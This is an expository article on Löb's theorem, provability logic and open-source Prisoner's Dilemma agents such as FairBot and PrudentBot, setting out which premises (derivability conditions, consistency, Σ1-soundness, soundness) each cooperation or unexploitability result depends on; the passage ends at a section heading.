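# Unproven assumptions behind formal results about self-referential agents

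## What a formal self-referential agent is, and Löb's theorem

A formal self-referential agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker whose rule for acting refers to its own program, its own proofs, or the proofs of another agent that is reasoning about it. Research on such agents applies mathematical logic, chiefly results that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955, to questions in game theory and decision theory.

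Two results are typical, one positive and one negative. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers two programs that read each other's source code before playing one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The paper proves that FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates, will cooperate with a copy of itself. The negative result concerns an agent about to hand its work to a successor. The agent would like a guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true, but it cannot prove this in general if the two share a proof system. Logicians call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics meant to avoid it.

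A theorem establishes its conclusion only under certain conditions, which may appear in its statement, appear only in its proof, or go unstated. Both of these results depend on Löb's theorem, so the search for their premises starts with the premises of that theorem.

### Arithmetic that can describe proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard axiom system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few of its axioms fix how zero, "add one", addition and multiplication behave. The rest are induction axioms: if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that a formula can express, so it has infinitely many. A machine can still check whether a given sentence is one of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes. Agents depend on this check, which lets a program run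 through all finite strings of symbols, pick out the correct PA proofs and act on what it finds.

PA's axioms are only about numbers, but Gödel showed how to represent formulas and proofs as numbers, called their codes. He assigned a number to each symbol, combined the numbers of the symbols in a formula into a single number, and did the same with the formulas in a proof. A finite calculation can check whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation. There is therefore a formula Prf(n, m) that PA proves when n codes such a proof and refutes when it does not. Putting "there is a number y such that" in front of Prf(y, x) gives a formula Prov(x), called the provability predicate. Logicians write □P for Prov applied to the code of P, and read it as "P is provable".

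If P has a proof in PA, PA also proves □P, because it can verify that a particular number codes that proof. If P has no proof, PA can still prove of each number separately that it does not code one. But these separate proofs do not amount to a proof of the general claim, covering infinitely many numbers, that no number codes a proof of P.

Barasz and colleagues treat an agent as an arithmetical formula X with one free variable. Replacing the variable with the number that encodes the opponent Y gives a sentence, X(Y). The agent cooperates if that sentence is true of the ordinary whole numbers and defects if it is false. FairBot's formula has to mention FairBot's own code, and it is not obvious that any formula can do this.

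### One self-referential sentence, step by step

The missing piece is the diagonal lemma, which states that for any property expressible in arithmetic, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code has that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* proves the lemma in general. The example below shows the construction for the property of being provable, using an invented code number of 5,000 (real ones are vastly larger).

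1. Let sub(m, n) be this operation: take the formula with code m, replace its variable with the number n, and return the code of the result. The operation is mechanical, so PA can represent it.
2. Write the formula B(x): "the sentence with code sub(x, x) has a proof in PA".
3. B(x) is a string of symbols, so it has a code. Suppose that the code is 5,000.
4. Put 5,000 in place of x. This gives a sentence H: "the sentence with code sub(5000, 5000) has a proof in PA".
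5. Work out sub(5000, 5000). The formula with code 5,000 is B(x), and replacing its variable with 5,000 gives B(5000), which is H. So sub(5000, 5000) is the code of H.
6. PA can verify the calculation in step 5. Hence PA proves H ↔ □H.

H contains a recipe for calculating its own code, rather than the code itself. The Stanford supplement notes that in the usual coding schemes a sentence could not contain its own code number. The main entry also warns against the phrase "says of itself", because the lemma gives only a provable equivalence, which means that both sides have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. For agents written as programs instead of formulas, Kleene's recursion theorem in computability theory does the same job, and programmers call the technique quining.

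Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether H is provable. The equivalence alone doesn't determine the answer, because H could be true and provable or false and unprovable. Similarly, when FairBot plays against a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look stable from outside. Löb answered Henkin's question three years later, using three facts about the provability predicate.

### The derivability conditions

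The three facts are the derivability conditions, here written for PA.

- D1: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- D2: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: PA proves □A → □□A.

D1 is a rule about what PA proves. It differs from the sentence A → □A, which PA does not prove in general. D2 states that provability is closed under modus ponens, the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". D3 formalizes D1 within PA, so that PA itself proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.

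*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a set of teaching notes, explains why PA meets conditions D1 to D3. For D1, if a number n codes a proof of A, PA can verify that it does and conclude that some number codes a proof of A. For D2, joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B. PA can describe this operation on code numbers and prove that it always works. D3 is much harder, because the argument for D1 has to be carried out inside PA. The notes estimate that this takes about a dozen pages, omit the proof and refer the reader to a 1993 book by George Boolos. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes the omitted proof. Every true Σ1 sentence, meaning one of the form "there is a number with this mechanically checkable property", is a theorem. D3 is a version of that fact, proved within the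 system.

Texts commonly cite a reference for D3 instead of proving it. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) calls an accurate justification of the conditions "technically not so easy" and finds few textbooks that give enough detail. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) explicitly includes the conditions as assumptions in its statement of Löb's theorem. For PA with its usual provability predicate, leaving out the proof is only a gap in exposition. For an agent with a different proof system or a different formula for "provable", the conditions are premises that somebody has to check.

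The numbering of these conditions varies between sources. The Stanford entry on incompleteness swaps D2 and D3, so when it reports that Robert Jeroslow proved the second incompleteness theorem in 1973 without "D3", the condition he dropped is the one about modus ponens, which is D2 in the list above. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) surveys other sets that can replace them, including a pair from Franco Montagna that is enough for Löb's theorem. D1 to D3 also don't define provability. One exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* is to show that the formula for "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies all three, even though that formula holds of every sentence, including false ones.

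### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) credits Löb's 1955 paper with the three conditions and with deriving the theorem from them.

The idea behind Löb's theorem comes from Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true". The paradox disappears because "P" no longer follows automatically from "P is provable", so that step has to be assumed as a hypothesis.

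So assume that PA proves □P → P. Every line below is a theorem of PA.

| Line | Theorem of PA | What the line uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → P) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → P)) | line 2 and D1 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → P) | line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □P) | line 4 and D2 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □P | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □P → P | the hypothesis |
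| 9 | □ψ → P | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | line 10 and D1 |
| 12 | P | lines 9 and 11 |

The right-hand column lists every premise: the diagonal lemma once, D1 twice, D2 twice, D3 once, the hypothesis once, and ordinary propositional logic throughout. The proof assumes neither consistency nor soundness, the property of proving only truths. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states the theorem for consistent theories, but it holds trivially for inconsistent ones, which prove every sentence, including P. Because soundness is not assumed, the theorem establishes that PA proves P, but not that P is true.

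Löb's theorem applies only when PA proves □P → P; it is not enough for the conditional to be true. If PA proves only truths, the conditional is true for every P, including "0 = 1". In that case it is true because "0 = 1" has no proof. The Stanford entry concludes from the theorem that PA can prove □P → P exactly when it can prove P.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. PA proves H ↔ □H, which includes □H → H, so by the theorem PA proves H. The theorem also explains the successor problem. An agent that wants to accept its successor's results without seeing the proofs needs □P → P for sentences P that it has not itself proved. By Löb's theorem, it can prove □P → P only if it can also prove P. This prevents the agent from trusting its own proof system in general, although the same theorem enables other agents to cooperate.

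### The second incompleteness theorem

Let ⊥ stand for a fixed contradiction, such as "0 = 1". The sentence ¬□⊥ then expresses that PA is consistent. It is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the formula □P → P from Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of P. So if PA proves ¬□⊥, it also proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it holds for any stronger system that meets the same conditions.

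PA can prove that everything follows from a contradiction, so it proves □⊥ → □A for every sentence A. A proof of ¬□A would therefore yield a proof of ¬□⊥, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any given sentence is unprovable in PA, and an agent confined to PA can never establish that another agent's search for a PA proof will fail. For this reason, Barasz and colleagues let some of their agents reason in stronger systems. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

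The second theorem concerns one sentence and one system, though people often take it to forbid more. It leaves open whether a mathematician can establish that PA is consistent by other means. Gerhard Gentzen did so in 1936, using a form of induction that PA cannot justify, along an ordering longer than the whole numbers (up to the ordinal ε₀). Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a proof of "F(n) for every n" compact if the proofs of all the separate cases fit inside some finitely axiomatised part of PA. He takes Gödel's theorem to rule out only compact consistency proofs, while mathematicians also use other kinds. This distinction makes little difference to the agents described here, because they need the single sentence ¬□⊥ as a theorem they can use in further proofs.

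It would in any case be poor evidence if a system did prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system does so as well.

### GL, the logic of "provable"

Nothing in the proof of Löb's theorem looked inside the box. One can therefore drop the arithmetic and keep the rules for □, and the result is Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL. Its formulas are built from propositional letters, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are

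- every tautology of propositional logic,
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A,

and it has two rules: modus ponens, and the step from a theorem A to □A. The last axiom is Löb's theorem in formalised form, which PA also proves. D3 is missing because it follows from the others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains: put A ∧ □A in place of A in the last axiom and simplify.

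Adding □A → A to GL, on the ground that what is provable is true, makes the logic inconsistent. The new axiom gives □⊥ → ⊥, and the second rule then gives □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom turns that into □⊥, and the new axiom then gives ⊥. Logics of knowledge usually do include □A → A, since one cannot know a falsehood, so a reader of a paper about agents should check what □ means in it.

GL is useful because it captures exactly the general principles about provability in PA that PA itself can prove. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a formula is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves every arithmetical sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences and its boxes with Prov. Unlike PA, GL has a decision procedure, which determines whether a formula is a theorem using an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the formula's length. Barasz and colleagues use the term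 "modal agents" for agents whose actions are determined by a GL formula about what is provable of the opponent. One can calculate how two such agents will play against each other. Two of them wrote a program that does this calculation and used it to check the paper's results.

### Consistent, Σ1-sound, sound

Löb's theorem concludes that PA proves P, but readers usually want to conclude that P is true. How far they must trust PA to take that step depends on what kind of sentence P is. Logicians distinguish three grades of reliability in a proof system.

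| Grade | Definition | What one may then believe |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | it proves no contradiction | its proofs that a computation never halts |
| Σ1-sound | it proves that a computation halts only if it does halt | its proofs that a computation halts, as well |
| Sound | every arithmetical sentence it proves is true of the ordinary whole numbers | all its arithmetical theorems |

Each grade includes the one above it. To see why the right-hand entry for consistency holds, suppose that a consistent system containing basic arithmetic proves that some program never halts, but the program halts after a million steps. Those steps are a finite calculation that the system can reproduce, so it would also prove that the program halts, which would make it inconsistent. Consistency does not rule out proofs of false claims that a program halts in the same way, because running such a program for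 any finite number of steps does not refute the claim.

The standard example of the gap is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" (□⊥). This system is consistent if PA is. If it proved a contradiction, PA alone would prove ¬□⊥, and by the second incompleteness theorem PA would be inconsistent. Yet the system proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one and stop, although the program runs forever if PA is consistent. The system also proves, for each particular number, that it does not code a contradiction in PA, while proving that some number does. An agent that reasoned this way would never contradict itself, but it would wait forever for the program to stop.

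Σ1-soundness is also weaker than soundness. A system is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also refuting that property for each individual number. Adding the false axiom "PA is not ω-consistent" to PA gives a system that is ω-consistent, and therefore Σ1-sound, but not sound. Papers on agents tend to assume full soundness in passing. For example, Barasz and colleagues presume "that Peano Arithmetic is sound" when they argue that no opponent can exploit FairBot. For each such result, it is worth checking whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

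### Four ways a premise can lack a proof

That argument assumes without proof that PA is sound and that the two players can read each other's code, but these are very different kinds of assumption.

Some premises cannot be proved in the agent's own system but can be proved in a stronger one. The consistency of PA is the clearest case. PA+1 includes it as an axiom, and Gentzen's proof derives it from a principle that one can examine on its own merits. These proofs offer a sceptic limited reassurance, because anyone who doubts a system has at least as much reason to doubt a stronger one. Few mathematicians doubt that PA is consistent, and the premise's unprovability is more of a practical problem for the agent, which has to reason without it, than for the reader.

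Other premises are open mathematical problems. The 2017 text of the Stanford entry on provability logic gives a related example. Solovay's theorem carries over from PA to many weaker systems, but nobody had shown whether GL is the complete logic of the provability predicate of IΔ₀+Ω₁, a system that restricts induction and does not guarantee that 2ˣ exists for every x. The theorems of GL hold for that system, but further principles might hold as well. A result about agents that needed GL to be complete for this system would be conditional on there being no such principles.

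A premise can also go unstated or be asserted without proof. Barasz and colleagues prove their theorems for agents that can search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. They then claim the same results for programs with limited search, saying that bounded versions of Löb's theorem are "well-known among logicians" and leaving the construction to the interested reader. They call this a "bait-and-switch". Such a premise may well be true, and even easy to prove, but until someone writes out the proof, the reader is relying on the authors' judgement. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Andrew Critch later found a version of Löb's theorem with explicit bounds on proof length and used it to build agents that cooperate.

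Finally, some assumptions are claims about the world, which no proof can establish. Observation or engineering has to show that each player has the other's true source code, that this code is what actually runs, and that a formula of arithmetic describes how some real system chooses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* judges that provability logic models an agent "not similar to a rational human interacting with the external world". A stronger axiom system would not answer that objection, because the objection is to the model, not the mathematics.

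## Listing the premises of a result: two agents that cooperate by proof

The sentence "FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself" leaves out the premises the result depends on. To judge the result, a reader has to list what the definitions and each line of the proof assume, restate the result as a conditional on those assumptions, and check whether the conclusion would still hold without each one. The paper by Barasz and colleagues suits this exercise because its proofs are only a few lines long. Its theorem about a second agent, PrudentBot, also combines four claims that rest on different premises.

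### The game and the programs

Suppose each player of the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version with exchanged source code. Instead of choosing a move, each player writes a program that takes another program's source code as input and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). If the two programs are A and B, the outputs A(B) and B(A) are the moves in one ordinary round.

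J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each found a cooperative program for this game in the 1980s. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Critch (2016) describes such equality tests as "a fragile condition". *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a workshop version of the same research, notes that the two original programs would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. Running the opponent's code to see what it does is no better, since two programs that do this will simulate each other forever.

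In a 2010 LessWrong post, Vladimir Slepnev proposed a program that instead searches for a proof about its opponent, now known as FairBot. The table gives its rule and those of three other agents. FB(X) stands for the sentence "FairBot cooperates with X", and similarly for the others; ⊤ is a trivially true sentence such as "0 = 0".

| Agent | Rule | What PA proves about it |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot (CB) | always cooperate | CB(X) ↔ ⊤ |
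| DefectBot (DB) | always defect | DB(X) ↔ ⊥ |
| FairBot (FB) | cooperate if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot | FB(X) ↔ □X(FB) |
| PrudentBot (PB) | cooperate if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot | PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)) |

The last formula uses the box for PA to express provability in PA+1. PA+1 adds only the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA, so it proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies the sentence.

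All four are modal agents. An agent X is modal if PA proves, for every opponent Z, that X(Z) is equivalent to a GL formula about how Z acts against X and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Every mention of Z's actions in the formula must be inside a box. With this requirement, a fixed-point theorem, which has premises of its own, guarantees that the equations for a pair of modal agents have a single solution up to provable equivalence. FairBot has rank 0, meaning that its list of simpler agents is empty, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because its list contains DefectBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it can treat two programs differently when their code differs, even if they always act alike, which a modal agent cannot do.

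Another premise concerns what counts as defecting. A program that searches all PA proofs can follow the first half of FairBot's rule, but if no proof exists it searches forever and never reaches the instruction to defect. LaVictoire and colleagues avoid this by giving their agents an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a sentence has a proof. In the arithmetical version, an agent defects whenever its sentence is false, so an opponent that searches forever counts as a defector. A comment under the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* objects that the mathematical presentation does not really settle what a program that never stops has done, and proposes letting the referee pick either move. The choice matters for exploitation but not for mutual cooperation between FairBots.

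### Two proofs of cooperation

In the shorter proof, we substitute FairBot for X in its own equation, so PA proves FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB). This includes □FB(FB) → FB(FB), so by Löb's theorem PA proves FB(FB).

FB(FB) is thus a Henkin sentence, provably equivalent to its own provability. An early LessWrong post, *AI cooperation in practice*, set the same puzzle for a program that checks all proofs up to some enormous size, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. The puzzle is to work out which value the program returns.

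The proof uses the diagonal lemma twice, once to write a formula for FairBot that mentions its own code and once in the proof of Löb's theorem, to produce the auxiliary sentence ψ. It relies on D1, D2 and D3 through its use of Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues call it a "tidy logical accident" that the two players are the same program, so a single sentence describes both moves. Their second proof uses two differently written FairBots instead. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Each line below is a theorem of PA.

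| Line | Theorem of PA | What the line uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A) | the two agents' definitions |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | D1 and D2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | line 4 and Löb's theorem |

The paper labels line 3 a "tautology", but it does not follow from propositional logic alone, which treats a boxed formula as a single atom. The full argument starts from the tautology (A ∧ B) → A. D1 puts a box around it, D2 turns the result into □(A ∧ B) → □A, and the same steps work for B. The step is valid here because PA satisfies both conditions, which Löb's theorem needs anyway. But someone who trusted the label while transferring the proof to agents with a different notion of "provable" would miss that line 3 depends on that notion.

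Neither list of premises includes the soundness of PA, or even its consistency. Normally, we have to trust PA to conclude from a PA proof that something happens. We don't need to here, because FairBot's rule is to cooperate if a certain proof exists, and Löb's theorem establishes that it does. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would still cooperate with its copy, along with every other opponent.

### FairBots that disagree about arithmetic

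A remark in the paper confirms that the result does not depend on soundness. Two FairBots still cooperate when one looks for proofs in PA plus "PA is inconsistent" and the other looks for proofs in PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent. These assumptions contradict each other, so at least one of the systems has a false axiom.

To see why, let □ still mean provability in plain PA. Both larger systems prove everything PA proves, and PA can verify this. So if PA proves A, then PA+1 also proves A, and FairBot 2 cooperates when it finds such a proof. This gives □A → B. The same reasoning for the other agent gives □B → A, and lines 2 to 5 follow as before. PA therefore proves A ∧ B, so both larger systems prove it too, and each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates.

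The proof requires a system S for which Löb's theorem holds. Each agent's proof system must prove everything that S proves, and S must be able to prove that both do. The last condition is easy to overlook, but without it S might not be able to prove the implications □A → B and □B → A.

### Cooperation without D3

D3 is the hardest of the derivability conditions to prove, so it is useful to know whether cooperation by proof depends on it. The theorem above does. A different result, which its users call Payor's lemma after James Payor, does not. It states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* applies it to a group, with x standing for "everyone in the group cooperates". On that reading □x → x says that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The hypothesis then says that verified trustworthiness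 is enough to make the group cooperate. The proof has six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the hypothesis.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Another post, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, points out that the proof of Payor's lemma needs neither D3 nor an arbitrary fixed point, and so works in every normal modal logic, the broad family of logics that satisfy D1 and D2. But agents whose rule has this form still need the diagonal lemma or a programming equivalent, because the rule mentions a sentence about the agents' own actions.

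In GL, Löb's axiom makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so an agent that tests for verified trustworthiness acts exactly like one that tests for verified cooperation. The two can differ only where D3 is in doubt. D3 is therefore a premise of the FairBot theorem, but a designer who could not establish it could still get cooperation with agents that test for verified trustworthiness.

### When can an opponent exploit FairBot?

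An agent is unexploitable if no opponent defects while the agent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues get this property for FairBot "by inspection", assuming that PA is sound. If FairBot cooperates with an opponent Y, then PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot, and if PA is sound, this is true. Here the argument does pass from "PA proves it" to "it is true", and the sentence proved is about Y's action, which FairBot does nothing to bring about by finding the proof.

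How much soundness the argument needs depends on which opponents are allowed, and for three classes of opponent one can say exactly.

If any arithmetical formula can be an opponent, as in the paper's definition, full soundness is both sufficient and necessary for FairBot to be unexploitable. Suppose FairBot's proof system proves some false sentence F. Let Y be the agent whose formula is F, whatever the input. FairBot finds the proof of F and cooperates, but Y defects because F is false, so Y exploits FairBot.

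Requiring FairBot's proof system to be consistent doesn't prevent this. Suppose FairBot uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", a system that is consistent if PA is. Its opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction, so the opponent's formula is □⊥. That sentence is an axiom of FairBot's system, so FairBot has a one-line proof that the opponent cooperates. FairBot therefore cooperates, but PA is in fact consistent, so the opponent defects and FairBot gets 0. The same FairBot cooperated successfully with its rival in PA+1. The false axiom did no harm in that case because neither agent needed it for its proof.

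The exploiter, written as a program, searches for a contradiction in PA, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise keeps searching. It never outputs D, so it exploits FairBot only if running forever counts as defection. If running forever counted as cooperation, the outcome would be mutual cooperation. When it counts as defection, the right premise for opponents that are programs is Σ1-soundness, because "Y halts and outputs C" is a claim that a computation halts.

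Suppose instead that every opponent halts when it reads FairBot's code. Consistency is then enough, because PA can reproduce any run that ends in D and so prove that Y does not output C. Say, for example, that a program searches only the first billion proofs for a contradiction in PA, finds none and defects. It cannot exploit even the FairBot with the false axiom, because that FairBot's system can check all billion proofs. Consistency is also necessary, since a FairBot with an inconsistent system cooperates with DefectBot.

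Modal agents can have rules that no program carries out, such as "cooperate if there is no proof of such and such". A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Yet More Modal Combat* suggests that against such opponents, soundness for a class of sentences called Δ2 is enough and full soundness is not needed. In fact, Σ1-soundness is enough if the opponent's formula combines boxed sentences using "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the system proved a false combination of this kind. The combination can be rewritten as a conjunction of "or" statements, at least one of which is false, and the system would prove that one too. Each part of the false statement wrongly claims either that some proof exists or that some proof does not exist. When a part wrongly claims that a proof does not exist, the system can verify the proof and eliminate that part. The system would then prove that at least one of several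 proofs exists when none does, which a Σ1-sound system cannot do.

Small changes to the agent can also change the premises. The discussion under *Is there only one FairBot?* includes a variant that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so its formula is □□X in place of □X. Like FairBot, it cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem. But showing that it is unexploitable requires soundness twice, once to remove each box, and consistency is no longer enough even when the opponent halts. For example, PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent system, but it proves that PA, and hence the system itself, proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. If the variant uses this system in place of PA, it cooperates with DefectBot, which halts at once.

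Whether FairBot can be exploited also matters for claims about equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) calls FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation", and states that two copies form a Nash equilibrium in which both cooperate. The cooperation follows from Löb's theorem. The equilibrium also requires that a player who gets 2 cannot get 3 instead, and the only way to get 3 is to defect against a FairBot that cooperates. So the equilibrium claim needs soundness, Σ1-soundness or consistency, depending on which programs the players may submit.

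### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. It gets 2 points, where defecting would have brought 3. Whether that is a fault is partly a question of values. Barasz and colleagues argue that it is a fault, because all sorts of things can play the part of CooperateBot. Their example is a cold virus that could have mutated into something worse but did not. Nobody would expect the patient to infect other people in return.

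Their remedy, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a test that CooperateBot fails. The theorem is that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

The test has to consult some third agent, because an agent of rank 0 cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Suppose PA proves that a rank-0 agent X cooperates with FairBot. By D1, PA then proves that this cooperation is provable. FairBot cooperates under exactly that condition, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X's formula depends only on how its opponent acts toward X, so PA proves that X acts the same way toward both.

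PrudentBot's test uses PA+1, which adds the consistency of PA as an axiom, because even FairBot and PrudentBot's own copy would fail the test in PA. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which would be a contradiction. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove if it is true. A PrudentBot that ran both of its searches in PA would never find a proof that FairBot passes, and would defect against it. It would also defect against its own copy, because its own defection against DefectBot is equivalent to the consistency of PA too.

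Once the test is in PA+1, the proof is similar to the earlier one. PA proves that if PA is consistent, PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. By D1, PA also proves that this conditional is provable, so it proves that PrudentBot's second condition holds against a copy of itself. This leaves PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB), another Henkin sentence, and Löb's theorem gives cooperation. Against FairBot, PA proves the second condition in the same way, and each agent then cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other does, as in the earlier proof. Neither result requires PA+1 to be consistent, because PrudentBot only needs to find a proof in PA+1, and that proof exists even if PA+1 also proves a contradiction.

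The claim that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot depends on the consistency of PA+1. PrudentBot defects only if it finds no PA+1 proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot never defects, and PA proves this, so such a proof exists exactly when PA+1 is inconsistent. Barasz and colleagues therefore prove this clause in PA+2, which has the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom. Their stated assumption that PA is sound already implies that PA+1 is consistent. If PA+1 were inconsistent, PA would prove its own inconsistency, which is impossible if PA is sound, because a sound system is consistent and proves only true statements.

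The consistency of PA alone would not be enough. If PA is again replaced with PA plus "PA is inconsistent", PrudentBot runs its DefectBot test in that system plus an axiom stating the system's consistency. The system already proves its own inconsistency, so adding the axiom makes it inconsistent. Every opponent then passes the DefectBot test, and PrudentBot acts just like FairBot.

The paper remarks that the test could use a much stronger system, PA+n for large n, which would let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. One such agent is the double-box variant of FairBot, which defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+1 is consistent. The original PrudentBot works in PA+1, so it cannot verify this defection and defects against the variant. With the test in PA+2, PrudentBot would cooperate, but the claim about CooperateBot would then need the slightly stronger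 premise that PA+2 is consistent.

### Unexploitable by whom, and better than what

A claim that an agent is unexploitable assumes a range of opponents, and for some agents that range matters more than the proof system. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It acts as FairBot does against every opponent, but a program can exploit it by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against all other code. This program halts, and replacing PA with a stronger system would not prevent the exploitation. Barasz and colleagues show that no modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents respond to what an opponent does and not to how its code is written.

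The paper does not prove that PrudentBot is the best agent of its kind, and it gives reasons to doubt that any useful version of that claim is true. If two modal agents ever act differently against a modal agent, some modal opponent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. The paper also describes a family of slow FairBots, which wait for proofs in increasingly strong systems. It claims that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with any member of the family that is slow enough. The paper only sketches how to begin the proof, explaining that the full version had "ballooned this section out of proportion". An argument that relied on this claim would have to list it as a premise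 whose full proof the paper does not include.

The table lists the main claims and their premises. All the claims also assume that each agent has the other's true code, and those about FairBot and PrudentBot assume unlimited proof search.

| Claim | Premise | What happens if the premise fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots cooperate | Diagonal lemma | There is no formula for FairBot, and the proof of Löb's theorem loses its first line |
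| | D1 and D2 | The proof of Löb's theorem fails, and so does line 3 of the two-agent proof |
| | D3 | The proof of Löb's theorem fails, though agents built on Payor's lemma still cooperate |
| FairBots with different proof systems cooperate | Both systems contain a common system that obeys Löb's theorem and can prove that they contain it | The two-agent proof cannot start, and the outcome is open |
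| No arithmetical formula exploits FairBot | FairBot's system is sound | An opponent whose formula is one of the system's false theorems exploits it |
| No program exploits FairBot, if running forever counts as defecting | FairBot's system is Σ1-sound | A program exploits it by waiting for a computation that the system wrongly proves will halt |
| No program that halts exploits FairBot | FairBot's system is consistent | DefectBot exploits it |
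| PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot | The premises for two FairBots, with the DefectBot test in PA+1 or a stronger system | With the test in PA, PrudentBot defects against both |
| PrudentBot is unexploitable | The same as for FairBot, by class of opponent | Opponents that also pass the DefectBot test can exploit it |
| PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot | PA+1 is consistent | PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2 points instead of 3 |

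## Is the agent's proof system consistent and sound?

The guarantees against exploitation, unlike the proofs of cooperation, assume that the agent's proof system is consistent, Σ1-sound or sound. PA cannot prove any of these properties about itself, so the arguments for them have to come from outside PA.

### Proofs from outside PA

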